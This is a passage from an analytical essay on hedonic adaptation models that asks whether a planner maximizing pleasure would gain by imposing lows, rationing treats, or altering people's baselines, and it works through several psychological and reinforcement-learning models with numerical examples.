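Under the second plan, the person gets nothing for nine periods. They feel −10, then −5, then −2.5 and so on, until their baseline has dropped almost to zero and the 100 units feel like +100. But that one period raises the baseline to about 50, so going back to 10 units feels like −40, −20, −10 and so on. The plan produces a gain of 80 only if the planner stops counting before these later losses, which add up to about −80.

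If the person dies at the end of the tenth period, no disappointment follows to cancel the gain. A planner maximizing net total pleasure who knew the date of someone's death would then have a reason to deprive them until the last day and provide everything then. That reason disappears if the planner knows only that there is a 5 percent chance of death each period. A unit is then worth 0.095 whenever the person receives it, but waiting ten periods cuts its expected value to about 0.057 because the person may die first, so the planner should spend the whole budget at once.

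### Counting only the pleasant periods

A maximizer of the gross total doesn't need a last day. Suppose it alternates between providing 0 and 10 units, again with α at 0.5. The baseline soon settles into a cycle, at 6.67 when an empty period begins and 3.33 when a full one begins, so the empty period feels like −6.67 and the full period like +6.67.

The net total of each cycle is zero. The gross total is 6.67 per cycle, or about 333 over a hundred periods. Providing 10 units in every period would use twice as many units and, once the person had adapted, would add nothing to either total. An agent that ignored pain would therefore prefer to keep the empty periods, because they save units and raise the gross total. It would also want them to be as bad as possible, because doubling the size of the swing doubles the gross total.

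### A fixed allowance of pleasure

The essayist Brian Tomasik suggests another way pleasures might cancel. In *Spending Your Pleasure Points* (2018), he describes himself as having a roughly fixed budget of pleasure that refills over time. Intense pleasures use up more of it at once, so someone who has a wonderful weekend of parties may enjoy the following week at work less than they otherwise would.

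On this view, people run out of capacity to enjoy things before they run out of things to enjoy. Someone who misses a pleasure keeps that capacity and will enjoy something else more, so restraint reduces their total pleasure only if they die with some capacity unused.

Tomasik doubts that suffering works like this. In his experience it brings no later pleasure beyond very mild relief, and he suggests that perhaps only time refills the budget. The net welfare of a life is then

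(pleasure allowance per day × days lived) − suffering

If the allowance is fixed at 10 units of pleasure a day, a thirty-day month can contain at most 300 units. If the planner makes three of those days miserable, at −20 each, the month can total at most 210, and nothing later makes up the difference. With a moving baseline, the planner would eventually break even.

Pain might still prevent later pain. Tomasik had esophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, when he was 15, and thinks it made him more resistant to minor pains for months or years. But he supposes that 10 units of pain now might prevent only 5 later, and notes that early suffering can cause lasting trauma. He calls his overall account "terribly oversimplified" and bases it mainly on his own experience. A dull Monday after a weekend of parties may also be due as much to lost sleep as to having used up a limited supply of pleasure.

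### Better than expected

People adjust to what they expect as well as to what they have had. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured how expectations affect happiness from one minute to the next. In a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. When they chose a gamble, they saw the result six seconds later. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they were.

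The participants began with £20 and finished with an average of £28.51. Their happiness did not rise with their earnings. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Rutledge and colleagues explained the ratings with an equation based on the guaranteed sums people accepted, the average (or expected) value of the gambles they chose, and the prediction errors when they saw the results. The effect of each faded quickly, and after five more choices a reward had about 8 percent of its original effect. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) gives the weights as 0.52 for guaranteed rewards, 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction error, with happiness measured in standard deviations. The table applies these weights to a guaranteed £1 and to a gamble with equal chances of £2 and nothing.

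| Event | From the certain sum | From expecting £1 | From the prediction error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts £1 | +0.52 | 0 | 0 | +0.52 |
| Gambles and gets £2 | 0 | +0.35 | +0.80 | +1.15 |
| Gambles and gets nothing | 0 | +0.35 | −0.80 | −0.45 |

Over many such gambles the prediction errors cancel, but the pleasure of expecting £1 remains, so the average effect is +0.35. Taken literally, the equation also implies that someone guaranteed £1 every time will stay happier for as long as the payments continue, so a planner who interrupted them would reduce total pleasure.

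The flat happiness ratings do not prove that people had adapted to their rewards. Happiness in this equation depends on the last few results, and participants' earnings grew because small wins added up, not because the wins got larger. The experiment never permanently improved or worsened the rewards. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people would revise their expectations after such a change, as the hedonic treadmill implies, but did not test this.

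The weights also give a planner a reason to lower people's expectations. If someone believes that a gamble is worth £1 less than it is, they lose 0.35 while waiting for the result and gain 0.80 when it arrives, a net gain of 0.45. That gain comes from deception and lasts only as long as the false belief. To lower expectations honestly, the planner would have to pay people less for a while, and the lost rewards would count against any gain.

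Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern among 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones and gave more than 200,000 happiness ratings. In 2021, Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the original results in a preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*.

The phone data are weaker evidence for prediction errors than their size suggests. Daswani and Leike reanalysed the ratings of 17,658 of the players. The equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with reported happiness, but a simple running total of recent rewards did almost as well, at 0.59. The average result was a gain of 5.5 points, while single wins and losses went as high as 220, so players could expect roughly nothing each time, which makes the prediction error about the same size as the reward.

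A smaller laboratory experiment by Rutledge and colleagues separates them better. Its 21 participants saw the results of only about half the gambles they chose. When they saw a result, a bigger reward made them happier and a higher expectation beforehand made them less happy, as we would expect if prediction errors matter. When they didn't see the result, a higher expectation made them happier. A planner could apparently give people a little pleasure by letting them hope and never telling them the result.

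### Why a well-informed person breaks even

Daswani and Leike go further and define happiness as prediction error alone. Their subject is reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn to choose actions from the rewards that follow, and they set aside whether such agents feel anything. Write r for the reward in some period and V for the agent's estimate of all its future rewards, discounted by δ. Then

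happiness = r + δ × V(after) − V(before)

An agent is happy, in this sense, when what it has just received and what it now expects add up to more than it expected a moment ago. Daswani and Leike imagine a passenger who receives a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her expectations for the future fall so far that she is unhappy overall. If she had already been certain that the plane would crash, the announcement would barely change her expectations, and she would be pleased with the drink.

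Good surprises can therefore come from luck or from having expected too little. An agent that knows its world perfectly never expects too little, so its good surprises come only from luck, and good and bad luck cancel out on average. If V is accurate, V(before) is by definition the average of r + δ × V(after) over everything that might happen next, so the average difference between the two is zero.

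The proof holds for every way of acting, so it applies to a life full of lows as well as a comfortable one. Suppose a planner gives someone a treat worth 10 on one day in five, chosen at random. Once the person has learned the odds, they expect 2 each day. They feel +8 on the day of the treat and −2 on each of the other four, for a total of zero. With a daily treat, the total would also be zero, because the treat would never be a surprise.

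For an agent that counted only pleasant surprises, however, the daily treat would score nothing, while the treat on one day in five would score 8 every five days, or 1.6 a day. The score is highest, at 2.5 a day, when the planner withholds the treat half the time. This is the prediction-error version of alternating between 0 and 10, and it gives a gross-total maximizer a reason to make rewards unreliable.

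Knowledge can also make lows worse than neutral. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that has learned the value of the best course of action, but follows another, can expect its happiness to be zero or below. Someone who knows that the planner could easily have provided the sandwich is in much the same position. Each low disappoints them because they know they could have avoided it, and the return to normal conditions brings no offsetting pleasure because they already regard those conditions as the standard.

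Daswani and Leike equate pleasure with reward, not with their measure of happiness. If they are right, a planner who wants the most pleasure should provide the most reward, and lows reduce the total. Their result that highs and lows cancel out applies to pleasure only if a person's pleasure at each moment consists of doing better than expected, and on Rutledge and colleagues' weights that is only part of it.

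### Surprises over a whole life

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, adds up prediction errors over time. He is interested in how people and machines choose their goals, and considers an agent that picks whichever goals should bring the largest total of prediction errors, with later ones discounted. Each error includes the estimate after an event and subtracts the estimate before it. As with the moving baseline, the estimates in the middle cancel. The estimate in the far future vanishes too, because discounting shrinks it to nothing as long as estimates stay within some limit. What remains is

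expected total of prediction errors = true value − value estimated at the start

If someone expects 40 units of reward from the rest of their life and will get 50, good surprises will outweigh bad ones by 10. If they expect 50, the surprises will cancel out. A planner can't change what the person expected at the start, so the only way to raise the net surprise is to raise the reward they actually get. Gershman points out that maximizing prediction errors is then the same as maximizing reward. Without discounting, a low that takes away 4 units of reward lowers the total by 4, and the recovery adds nothing beyond the ordinary rewards it restores.

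Gershman also cites experiments in which people preferred rising payments to falling ones, even when the rising payments added up to less. He suggests that they were seeking positive prediction errors. But his own sum doesn't seem to give a planner a reason to start low. If the starting estimate is fixed, the total depends only on the rewards, and discounting makes a late payment worth less than an early one. People's choices in advance also don't show how much they enjoy each payment when it comes.

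To get his result, Gershman has to assume that the person's estimates stay fixed, or change only slowly, while the errors add up. That is a large assumption here, because a low can make ordinary conditions feel good only by lowering what the person expects, and a fixed estimate rules that out.

Suppose the person does learn, as simple learning programs do, by changing their estimate of a situation's value by α times the prediction error each time they meet it. The undiscounted errors they feel in that situation then sum to (final estimate − starting estimate)/α, for the same reason as with the baseline. A run of bad dinners lowers what the person expects of dinner, and the good dinners that follow are pleasant surprises until expectations have recovered, by which point the pleasant surprises have cancelled out the unpleasant ones. The total stays above zero only if expectations end up higher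 than they began, and better dinners would achieve that without the bad ones. An agent that always expected the worst could be pleasantly surprised at every step, as Daswani and Leike note, but that requires changing how it forms expectations rather than making its experiences worse.

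## The case for rationing pleasures and keeping lows rare

The moving-baseline model does not include satiation. If two people are used to the same dinners, it predicts that they will enjoy tonight's dinner equally, even if one finished a large lunch an hour ago. But people tire of things and recover, so a planner can raise total pleasure by choosing when someone gets a pleasure as well as how much.

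### Habit and satiation together

Baucells and Sarin put both effects into one model. It keeps the moving baseline, b, which adjusts as before, and adds a satiation level, s, which rises when someone consumes more than they are used to and wears off with time:

feeling = v(s + x − b) − v(s)

s(next) = γ(s + x − b)

Here γ is the share of satiation that remains one period later, and v converts amounts into feelings. In their examples, v is the square root of amounts above zero and −2.25 times the square root of the shortfall for amounts below zero, so losses weigh more than gains. A person feels the difference that the latest consumption makes to how satisfied they already were.

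People hardly adapt to some goods, such as food, so b stays at 0 for these goods. A meal of one unit gives someone who isn't sated a pleasure of 1. If γ is 0.5 and they eat the same meal again in the next period, they get √1.5 − √0.5, or about 0.52. If they wait one period longer, they get 0.62. The wait itself isn't unpleasant, because a period without a meal feels neutral when the baseline is 0.

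Even so, the planner shouldn't skip meals. Someone who eats in every period settles at a pleasure of about 0.41 per meal, while someone who eats in every other period gets 0.58 per meal but only 0.29 per period. Each skipped meal improves the next one by less than the skipped meal would have given. If there is a second, equally good food that satiates separately, the planner can alternate the two and provide 0.58 in every period. Spacing out a pleasure therefore increases total pleasure when something else fills the gap, or when the person can later have what they skipped.

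Suppose the sandwich at six o'clock is half the size of dinner and half its satiating effect has worn off by eight. By the same equations, eating it reduces the pleasure of dinner from 1 to 0.62 but adds 0.71, so the total rises to 1.33.

In this model, someone who goes without for long enough has a satiation level below zero, which Baucells and Sarin interpret as craving. They find that an extra unit is worth most to someone who is moderately short. One unit is worth 1 to someone at neutral, 2.45 to someone 0.75 units short, and only 0.93 to someone 2 units short. This is because feeling changes fastest close to neutral, and someone 2 units short is still a full unit short after eating one. A planner with a fixed portion to give would therefore gain nothing by making someone very hungry first.

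Going without a pleasure also reduces total pleasure least after a person has had plenty of it. Baucells and Sarin give the example of a tennis player who doesn't mind missing a day after playing all week. If the player's baseline is 1 and their satiation level is 4, missing a game lowers their pleasure by √4 − √3, or about 0.27, compared with 2.25 if no satiation has built up.

### Rising, U-shaped and alternating plans

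The best way to spend a fixed budget depends on whether habit formation or satiation has the stronger effect. If people form habits but never tire of anything, and their baseline starts low, consumption should start small and rise, for the same reason that waiting was better in the earlier fixed-budget examples.

Where people tire of things but form no habits, the best plan is to consume more in the first and last periods and a constant, lower amount in between. *Satiation in Discounted Utility* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) models this case. With 100 units, five periods and γ at 0.5, a plan of 20, 10, 10, 10 and 50 gives a total pleasure of about 13.0. The first period can be larger because the person starts with no satiation, and the last because no later periods remain for its satiation to affect. Consuming 20 units in every period would give 12.7, so the gain is small.

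Baucells and Sarin prove that when both effects operate, consumption generally rises over the best plan, except perhaps between the first and second periods. The proof assumes that the person starts with no habit and no satiation, that the planner doesn't discount later periods, and that each extra unit of consumption adds pleasure, but less than the one before. Someone already used to 10 units a period would experience the low start of a rising plan as a loss. The plan also relies on a known end, and Baucells and Sarin expect the best plan to rise less steeply when the end is uncertain.

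Alternation works best when the planner can vary the type of pleasure but not the amount. In one example, a person chooses between two cuisines on each of ten evenings. They prefer cuisine A, but they tire of it and slowly get used to it, and neither happens with cuisine B.

| Plan | Evenings | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever is better that evening | A every time | 3.91 |
| Simple alternation | A B A B A B A B A A | 4.12 |
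| Best possible | A B A B A B A A A A | 4.16 |

On the second evening, cuisine A would give 0.42 units of pleasure and cuisine B only 0.29. But choosing B raises the pleasure of A on the third evening from 0.39 to 0.54, so a loss of 0.13 on the second evening leads to a gain of 0.15 on the third. Someone who chooses the more enjoyable cuisine each evening never makes that exchange and ends up with the 88th best of the 1,024 possible sequences, while alternating between the two gives the fourth best.

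The B evenings become less pleasant as the habit of A grows, so the best plan eventually stops alternating. Baucells and Sarin show the same limit with three equally good pleasures. If people adapt very slowly, with α at 0.01 or less, the best plan rotates all three. At 0.05 it alternates between two and never introduces the third. At 0.1 or above it provides the same one every time, because a person who had acquired several habits would always be missing something. The best plan in the model therefore avoids rationing a pleasure to which someone adapts quickly, since that would cause regular small lows.

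People tend to plan their own pleasures badly. Baucells and Sarin imagine a hungry shopper dividing a budget of 100 over ten days between a food that satiates and another good that doesn't. The best division is about 25 for the food and 75 for the other good, which gives a total pleasure of 18.2. A shopper who assumes that today's hunger will last spends 50 on each, expecting 22.4 but getting 17.0. A planner who relied on what hungry people ask for would therefore ration too little, though in this case the mistake reduces total pleasure by only about 7 percent.

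### The highest peak and the largest total

Abstinence is useful in this model for reaching the highest possible peak, which is a different goal from maximizing total pleasure. The consumer described earlier, who had 100 units, reached the highest peak by consuming nothing for four periods before the final one. Baucells and Sarin compare this to living simply for a few days before an anniversary outing. The table compares that plan with two others, using totals calculated from the model's equations with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.5.

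| Consumption over six periods | Best moment | Worst moment | Net total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 26, 0, 0, 0, 0, 74 | 12.0 | −5.4 | 6.4 |
| 3, 3, 5, 7, 10, 72 | 6.2 | +0.7 | 11.9 |

The plan in the last row gives the largest net total that the equations allow over six periods (in whole units). Its best moment is only about half as good as the abstinence plan's, but its total is nearly twice as large, and the person never falls below neutral.

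About 8.3 of the peak of 12 comes from the consumption itself and about 3.7 from ending the craving. The second part depends heavily on loss aversion. If losses weighed no more than gains, ending the craving would contribute only 1.6, and the same plan would peak just under 10, no higher than the peak from saving everything for the end.

Whether a planner should impose a period of abstinence therefore depends on whether the goal is a wonderful evening or a good week. Baucells and Sarin note that people's later judgments of an experience depend heavily on its peak and its end, so a planner rewarded for good reviews would lean towards abstinence. They doubt that maximizing the peak is rational when planning ahead.

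### Putting experiences in order

Planners of services such as guided tours face the related problem of arranging a given set of activities. Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, assume that customers get used to the level of service they receive and gradually forget earlier parts of the experience. They conclude that a short experience should build steadily to its best activity, while a long one should start well, weaken in the middle and finish strongly. They recommend spending most of a long experience on the weakest activities so that it improves steeply at the end.

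That last recommendation is a poor guide for a planner who counts pleasure as people feel it. Das Gupta and colleagues give extra weight to the end because customers remember it better, but an hour in the dull middle counts as much as any other hour in a sum of momentary feelings. They also favour a steep improvement because people get used to things. That reason still applies, and it supports putting weaker activities before stronger ones, but making the weak activities longer takes time that the person could have spent on something better.

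Bad experiences can also spoil what follows. Deshmane, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Roels, in *The Engineering of Consumer Experiences under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast*, allow for this with a model in which satisfaction depends on the past in two opposite ways. High quality in the past makes the present seem worse by contrast, while having enjoyed the past puts people in a mood to enjoy the present. In simplified form, with c and p for the strengths of these effects,

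satisfaction = quality − c × past quality + p × past enjoyment

where the past terms are running averages. If only contrast operates and later activities count as much as earlier ones, the best activity should come last. If only mood carries over, it should come first. With both, it may belong in the middle. Deshmane and colleagues also find that, when outcomes are uncertain, it can be worth holding the best activity in reserve to recover from something that goes wrong.

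The equation makes it possible to work out what an induced low would do. Over a long sequence, lowering quality by one unit for one period changes total satisfaction by

−(1 − c)/(1 − p)

Suppose c is 0.5, p is 0.3 and the planner lowers quality by 4 units. The person loses 4 at once and regains 2 through contrast. The remaining loss of 2 also dampens their mood during later activities, so the total loss is about 2.9. When c is 1 and p is 0, the low cancels out, as with the simple moving baseline. As long as p is below 1, a low increases the total only if c is above 1, meaning the person regains more through contrast than they lost.

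Deshmane and colleagues fitted their model to online ratings of films, books, tourist attractions and restaurants, and found both effects in all four. For everything except films, the contrast appeared only when the analysis took account of how much people had enjoyed their earlier choices. Without that adjustment, higher past quality went with higher ratings. Online reviews don't record how people felt from minute to minute, and the study didn't randomly assign good and bad experiences. Still, the pattern gives a planner reason to doubt that a disappointing lunch will make someone enjoy the afternoon more.

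### Judging by range and rank

A stronger argument for occasional lows comes from the psychologist Allen Parducci. In his range-frequency theory, people judge an event against a set of similar events, which he calls its context, in two ways. The range value, R, is how far the event lies between the worst and the best in the context. The frequency value, F, is the proportion of events in the context that rank below it. The judgment is a weighted average of the two:

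J = wR + (1 − w)F

All these values run from 0 to 1, and a J of 0.5 is neutral. A win of 14 cents has a range value of 0.65 if someone's winnings range from 1 to 21 cents, but 0.35 if they range from 7 to 27 cents.

Ranks are always spread evenly from bottom to top, so F averages 0.5 whatever happens to a person. The average of R does depend on what happens. It is above 0.5 when most events lie near the top of the range, and this gives a formula for the average judgment:

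mean J = 0.5 + w × (mean − midpoint)/range

Pleasure and displeasure always balance in Helson's theory, where the mean is neutral, but in Parducci's they balance only when the mean falls at the midpoint between the worst and best events. A person can be pleased most of the time if most of their experiences are close to the best they know and a few are much worse, a pattern statisticians call negative skew.

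Parducci tested this in 1968, in an experiment he also describes in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*. On each trial, participants turned over one of three cards, won the amount shown, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. All three cards in a trial had the same value, so the experimenter controlled the winnings. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, with larger amounts more frequent. Another group won between 7 and 27 cents, with smaller amounts more frequent.

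Both groups won 14 cents on average. The first group's mean rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4, close to the 4.5 and 3.5 that the formula predicts with w at 0.5. None of the 30 people in the second group had an average rating as high as the first group's. The second group was less satisfied even though its worst and best wins were both 6 cents higher.

On this theory, a rare treat can do harm. Parducci (2011), in *Utility versus pleasure*, considers replacing one of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30 cents. Everyone would then win more money, but the predicted average satisfaction falls to neutral because 21 cents is no longer the top of the range. He also built a computer game in which players choose where a door-to-door salesman works and score points for the salesman's predicted pleasure. As players practise, they increasingly choose the more profitable neighbourhoods, where typical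 earnings are lower relative to the occasional big sales, and their scores fall.

Smith, Diener and Wedell (1989), in *Intrapersonal and Social Comparison Determinants of Happiness*, found the same effect of skew in 158 students, who looked at sets of test scores or tips and rated how satisfied they would be with particular ones. When the scores or tips were presented as the students' own, ratings on an 11-point scale averaged 5.88 for a set with most values near the bottom of the range and 6.41 for a set with the same mean but most values near the top. Ratings averaged 6.28 for a third set, also mostly near the top but with every score higher, so better scores overall produced no more satisfaction.

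The students were imagining these events, and the difference of about half a point is small on such a long scale. Smith and colleagues attribute the small difference to the weight that students gave to rank. For their own events, w was about 0.29, well below the 0.5 that fitted Parducci's data. The lower w is, the less skew can raise the average.

### How bad a rare low has to be

According to Smith and colleagues, Parducci concluded that people should give up rare events that are far better than the rest, and that a few very unpleasant events may make them happier on average. But Smith and colleagues also describe a 1975 study by Philip Brickman in which participants, asked to divide an imaginary $120 over 24 days, did not choose this pattern. Most chose to spend little on most days and lavishly on a few, and nobody chose to live well on most days and badly on a few. When other participants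 rated both kinds of budget, they gave higher ratings to the kind nobody had chosen.

The table uses Parducci's formula, with w set to 0.5, to work out what a maximizer would do. Parducci does not go through these cases himself.

| Ordinary outcomes | Added low | Mean judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 21 | 19 | 0.70 |
| Ten at 21 | 1 | 0.70 |
| One at each level from 11 to 21 | none | 0.50 |
| One at each level from 11 to 21 | 1 | 0.59 |
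| One at each level from 11 to 21 | −19 | 0.65 |

When all the good outcomes are equal, the depth of the low makes no difference. Whether the low is 19 or 1, it is at the bottom of the range and the others are all at the top, so each good outcome gets a judgment of 0.775 and the low gets 0. A maximizer could therefore gain as much from occasionally serving a slightly plainer dinner as from a day of hunger. With w at 0.29, the average judgment falls from 0.70 to 0.62, but a mild low still works as well as a severe one.

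The low should also be as rare as possible. If every other outcome is equally good, the mean judgment is 0.75 minus half the share of outcomes that are low. One low in a hundred gives a mean of 0.745, one in eleven gives 0.70, and one in two gives 0.50, which is neutral. Repeating the low has no benefit while the person still compares their experiences with the last low.

Deeper lows start to help when the ordinary outcomes vary. With one outcome at each level from 11 to 21, those near 11 are unsatisfying because they lie at the bottom of the range. Adding a low at 1 moves them to the middle. The low falls half a scale length below neutral, while the other eleven outcomes total 1.6 scale lengths above it. A low at −19 raises them further, but the benefit tapers off because no single low, however deep, can raise the average above 0.71.

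This argument for severe lows depends on an implausible feature of the theory. The worst event in a context always scores 0, whether it is a dull dinner or a broken leg, so making it worse does not lower its score. In the last two rows of the table, lowering the worst outcome from 1 to −19 raises the sum of all twelve judgments by 0.69. If the deeper low actually felt worse by more than 0.69 of the whole scale, as it would be reasonable to expect of any serious pain, the person would be worse off.

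The maximizer does better if it can bring the ordinary outcomes closer together near the top. A trivial low is then enough to reach 0.70, which is more than it would get by leaving the outcomes spread out and adding a low of −19. Removing rare treats can also help. Ten outcomes at 15 and one at 30 average only 0.30, because the ten are all at the bottom of the range. The formula gives no answer for a life in which every outcome is identical, because the range is then zero. It therefore can't show that a perfectly even life would be neutral, or that such a life needs a low to become pleasant.

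Parducci's theory conflicts with Baucells and Sarin's over large treats that people expect or that come in the middle of a life. Baucells and Sarin's rising plans save most of the budget for one final period. The range-frequency formula gives one such plan, with consumption of 3, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 72, an average pleasure of only 0.35, but the formula ignores order. An unexpected treat in the last period doesn't make the other periods less pleasant, because people can't compare earlier periods with a treat they don't know is coming, and no later periods follow it.

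### Whether the ratings measure pleasure

People's ratings may also have little to do with how they feel. People asked to describe weights from "very light" to "very heavy" will probably call the heaviest one very heavy even if they could lift it with a finger. Participants who rate winnings from 1 to 7 may likewise save 7 for the largest amount and spread the others below it. Their ratings would then change with the context while their pleasure stayed the same.

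Parducci's own results make this a serious possibility. He finds that negative skew raises average ratings of the size of squares and numbers about as much as it raises ratings of satisfaction with money, yet people who rate a square as larger aren't reporting more pleasure. In 2011 he acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether ratings of pleasantness show how much pleasure people experience.

Contrast does affect some decisions that don't involve rating scales. Bhargava analysed speed dating, in which people meet a series of partners and say yes or no to each. Participants were less likely to say yes to someone after meeting an attractive partner. Only recent meetings had this effect, which occurred almost entirely among men and weakened with experience. However, a yes or no shows whether someone wants another date, and people can want something without enjoying it.

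Some researchers argue that people judge their pay against the group's average and its highest or lowest salary, and that exact rank doesn't matter. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* replies that the studies behind this claim were not a powerful test of rank effects. If people judged only by range, w would be 1 and rare lows would help more: ten outcomes at 21 and one low would average 0.91. If people compared outcomes only with the average, highs and lows would cancel again.

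A maximizer that is unsure whether the ratings reflect real pleasure has a further reason to keep lows mild. If the theory is wrong, lowering one outcome makes the others no more pleasant, and the person only loses enjoyment. Lowering an outcome from 21 cents to 19 loses 2 cents' worth, while lowering it to −19 loses 40 cents' worth. When the ordinary outcomes are equally good, the theory predicts the same benefit from either low, so the severe one adds only risk.

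### Lows that nobody has to live through

In range-frequency theory, a low affects how a person judges other experiences by being one of the things they compare them with, and it may not have to happen to do this. Smith and colleagues point out that the range people have in mind often extends beyond their recent experience and can include imagined events or other people's misfortunes. In their study, students rating their own events seemed to extend the range beyond the scores they saw more than students comparing people in a group did.

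Imagined lows would be better for the maximizer than real ones, because nobody has to suffer them. In the earlier example of eleven outcomes from 11 to 21, adding a real low at 1 raises the average judgment from 0.50 to 0.59. If the person only imagines that low, but it counts in their comparisons just as a real one would, the average judgment of the eleven outcomes they experience is 0.65. A real low would have to be at −19 to produce the same average. Even if the imagined low extends the range without affecting the ranks, the average is about 0.63.

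Remembered lows could do the same, and most people already have some. A planner would then only need to remind someone of a miserable holiday before they set off on a better one, much as Brickman and Campbell thought an adult could benefit from recalling an unhappy childhood. It is unclear from the formula how long an experience stays in the context, or whether a memory counts as much as something that happened this morning. If memories fade from the comparison within days, the maximizer would have to renew them and subtract any distress the reminders caused.

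Imagination can also extend the range upwards. If the same person pictures an outcome of 31 that they never get, the average judgment of their eleven real outcomes falls to 0.35. Smith and colleagues suggest that this could lead to depression, because most of what happens to the person would seem disappointing. A maximizer that accepted the theory would have as much reason to stop people from thinking about better lives as to remind them of worse ones. It could do either without worsening their circumstances, so a rule that only forbade it to cause lows would not stop it.

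## The case for changing the baseline instead

A maximizer that reminds someone of a miserable holiday can make the next one feel better without improving it. A more capable maximizer might alter whatever in the brain sets the baseline, so that ordinary conditions feel good. It would then have little reason to manage adaptation with cold rooms and late dinners, because it could produce the pleasure without them.

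Suppose someone has got used to a level of 10, with α at 0.5. If the maximizer raises C, the part of feeling that doesn't depend on comparison, by 5, the person feels +5 in every period, or +500 over a hundred periods. The maximizer could instead lower the baseline to 6 and hold it there, so that 10 always feels like +4.

| Change | Feeling at 10 | Feeling if the level later falls to 2 |
|---|---|---|
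| None | 0 | −8, −4, −2, and so on towards 0 |
| Raise C by 5 | +5 | −3, +1, +3, and so on towards +5 |
| Freeze the baseline at 6 | +4 | −4 in every period |

Someone with a frozen baseline never tires of comfort but also never gets used to hardship. Raising C lets people keep adapting, which protects them against lasting misfortune.

### Pearce's proposal

David Pearce, whom Bastian criticized, has proposed something close to raising C. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will end suffering in all sentient life and replace it with "gradients of bliss". People would still feel better at some times than others, but even their worst moments would be pleasant. HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of talks by Pearce, recommends keeping the hedonic treadmill but having people return to a much higher level of happiness.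 Someone who preferred Mozart to Beethoven would still prefer Mozart, but would enjoy both more. Pearce also considers brain stimulation and drugs as direct routes, but he favours genetic change.

In an interview also called *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce and Joy (2025) discuss Pearce's view that only reducing suffering matters ethically. He would refuse to let one child suffer for the sake of a joyful city, but he thinks that people who want to maximize happiness should support the same project. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* quotes his argument that better surroundings alone can't permanently raise the level to which people's happiness returns.

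One objection is that happiness is possible only by contrast with misery. Pearce replies that some people endure depression or physical pain all their lives, and that it would be cruel to claime they don't really suffer because they have no joyful memories for comparison. By the same reasoning, lasting happiness may be possible without periods of misery.

Chronic pain is strong evidence against the view that feeling is nothing but contrast. If that view were right, a person whose pain had stayed the same for years would feel neutral, but many people in chronic pain still suffer. Chronic pain is weaker evidence that pleasure can last in the same way, because natural selection could have favoured pain that persists until an injury heals without favouring pleasure that persists long after a meal.

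Better evidence comes from people who are exceptionally cheerful nearly all the time but still respond to events. Pearce's example is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic condition who feels very little pain or anxiety. He wants researchers to study people like her to look for less obvious drawbacks. Cases like hers suggest that a high C is possible, but they don't show how far anyone could raise it in other people.

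A high enough C would also remove one incentive to cause lows. In the earlier example, alternating between 0 and 10 units felt like −6.67 and +6.67, which benefited a maximizer of the gross total because that total leaves out the bad periods. If C is 7, the two periods feel like +0.33 and +13.67, an average of 7, which is the same as providing 10 units every time. Alternating then has no advantage, because no moment is below neutral and the gross and net totals are the same.

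In *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (2020), Pearce and Bastian debated whether this could work. Bastian repeated his view that pleasure fades without something worse to compare it with. Pearce replied that a 25 percent pay rise may disappoint someone whose colleagues got 50 percent, but he thinks an improvement to the brain's reward system would not. In his closing statement, Bastian suggested that in a world without pain, low levels of bliss might come to feel uncomfortable. They disagree about whether C can rise without the baseline catching up, and only experiments on people could settle it.

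Bastian also doubted that a drop in pleasure could replace pain as an alarm. Sudden pain makes people pull their hands off a stove, but a little less bliss might only make touching it less appealing.

### The same choices with more pleasure

A drop in bliss would be enough to teach a simple learning agent to avoid harm. Daswani and Leike point out that adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which actions are best. If touching the stove is worth −10 and leaving it alone is worth 0, adding 20 to both gives 10 and 20, and the agent still does better to leave it alone. A human body may not work like this, because fear and pain trigger fast responses that a fall from 20 to 10 might not. If so, Pearce's proposal would require rebuilding those responses as well as raising the baseline, C.

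If pleasure is reward, as Daswani and Leike assume, the extra 20 increases the agent's pleasure by 20 in every period. If pleasure is doing better than expected, the increase disappears once the agent has learned to expect the extra reward. With a discount factor δ, an extra d in every period raises an accurate estimate of future reward by d/(1 − δ), and the average prediction error returns to zero. On that theory, a maximizer would have to change how people form expectations.

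### An agent that always expects the worst

Daswani and Leike describe the extreme case. Suppose rewards range from −1 to +1 and δ is 0.9. The worst possible future, a reward of −1 in every period, is then worth −1/(1 − 0.9), or −10. Now fix the agent's estimate of its future at −20, whatever happens to it. Its prediction error at each step is

r + 0.9 × (−20) − (−20) = r + 2

The agent's surprise always lies between +1 and +3, so even the worst outcome is pleasant. The surprise doesn't fade with repetition because the agent never revises its estimate.

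But the agent no longer acts sensibly. It chooses actions by comparing the future reward it expects from each, and it now expects the same from all of them, so it is as likely to walk into a fire as to eat. It could survive only if somebody else made its decisions. A planner who made them to maximize the sum of the agent's prediction errors would still have no reason to cause lows, because that sum always equals the total reward plus 2 per step. The planner would do best by providing as much reward as possible.

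Milder pessimism can also reduce happiness. In another of their examples, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or accept a reward of -1 to move to a place that gives 2 at every step. If it expects moving to be slightly worse than staying, it never moves and never has a pleasant surprise. If it expects moving to be slightly better, it has one unhappy step and then many happy ones, until it has learned what the new place is worth.

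### What adaptation is for

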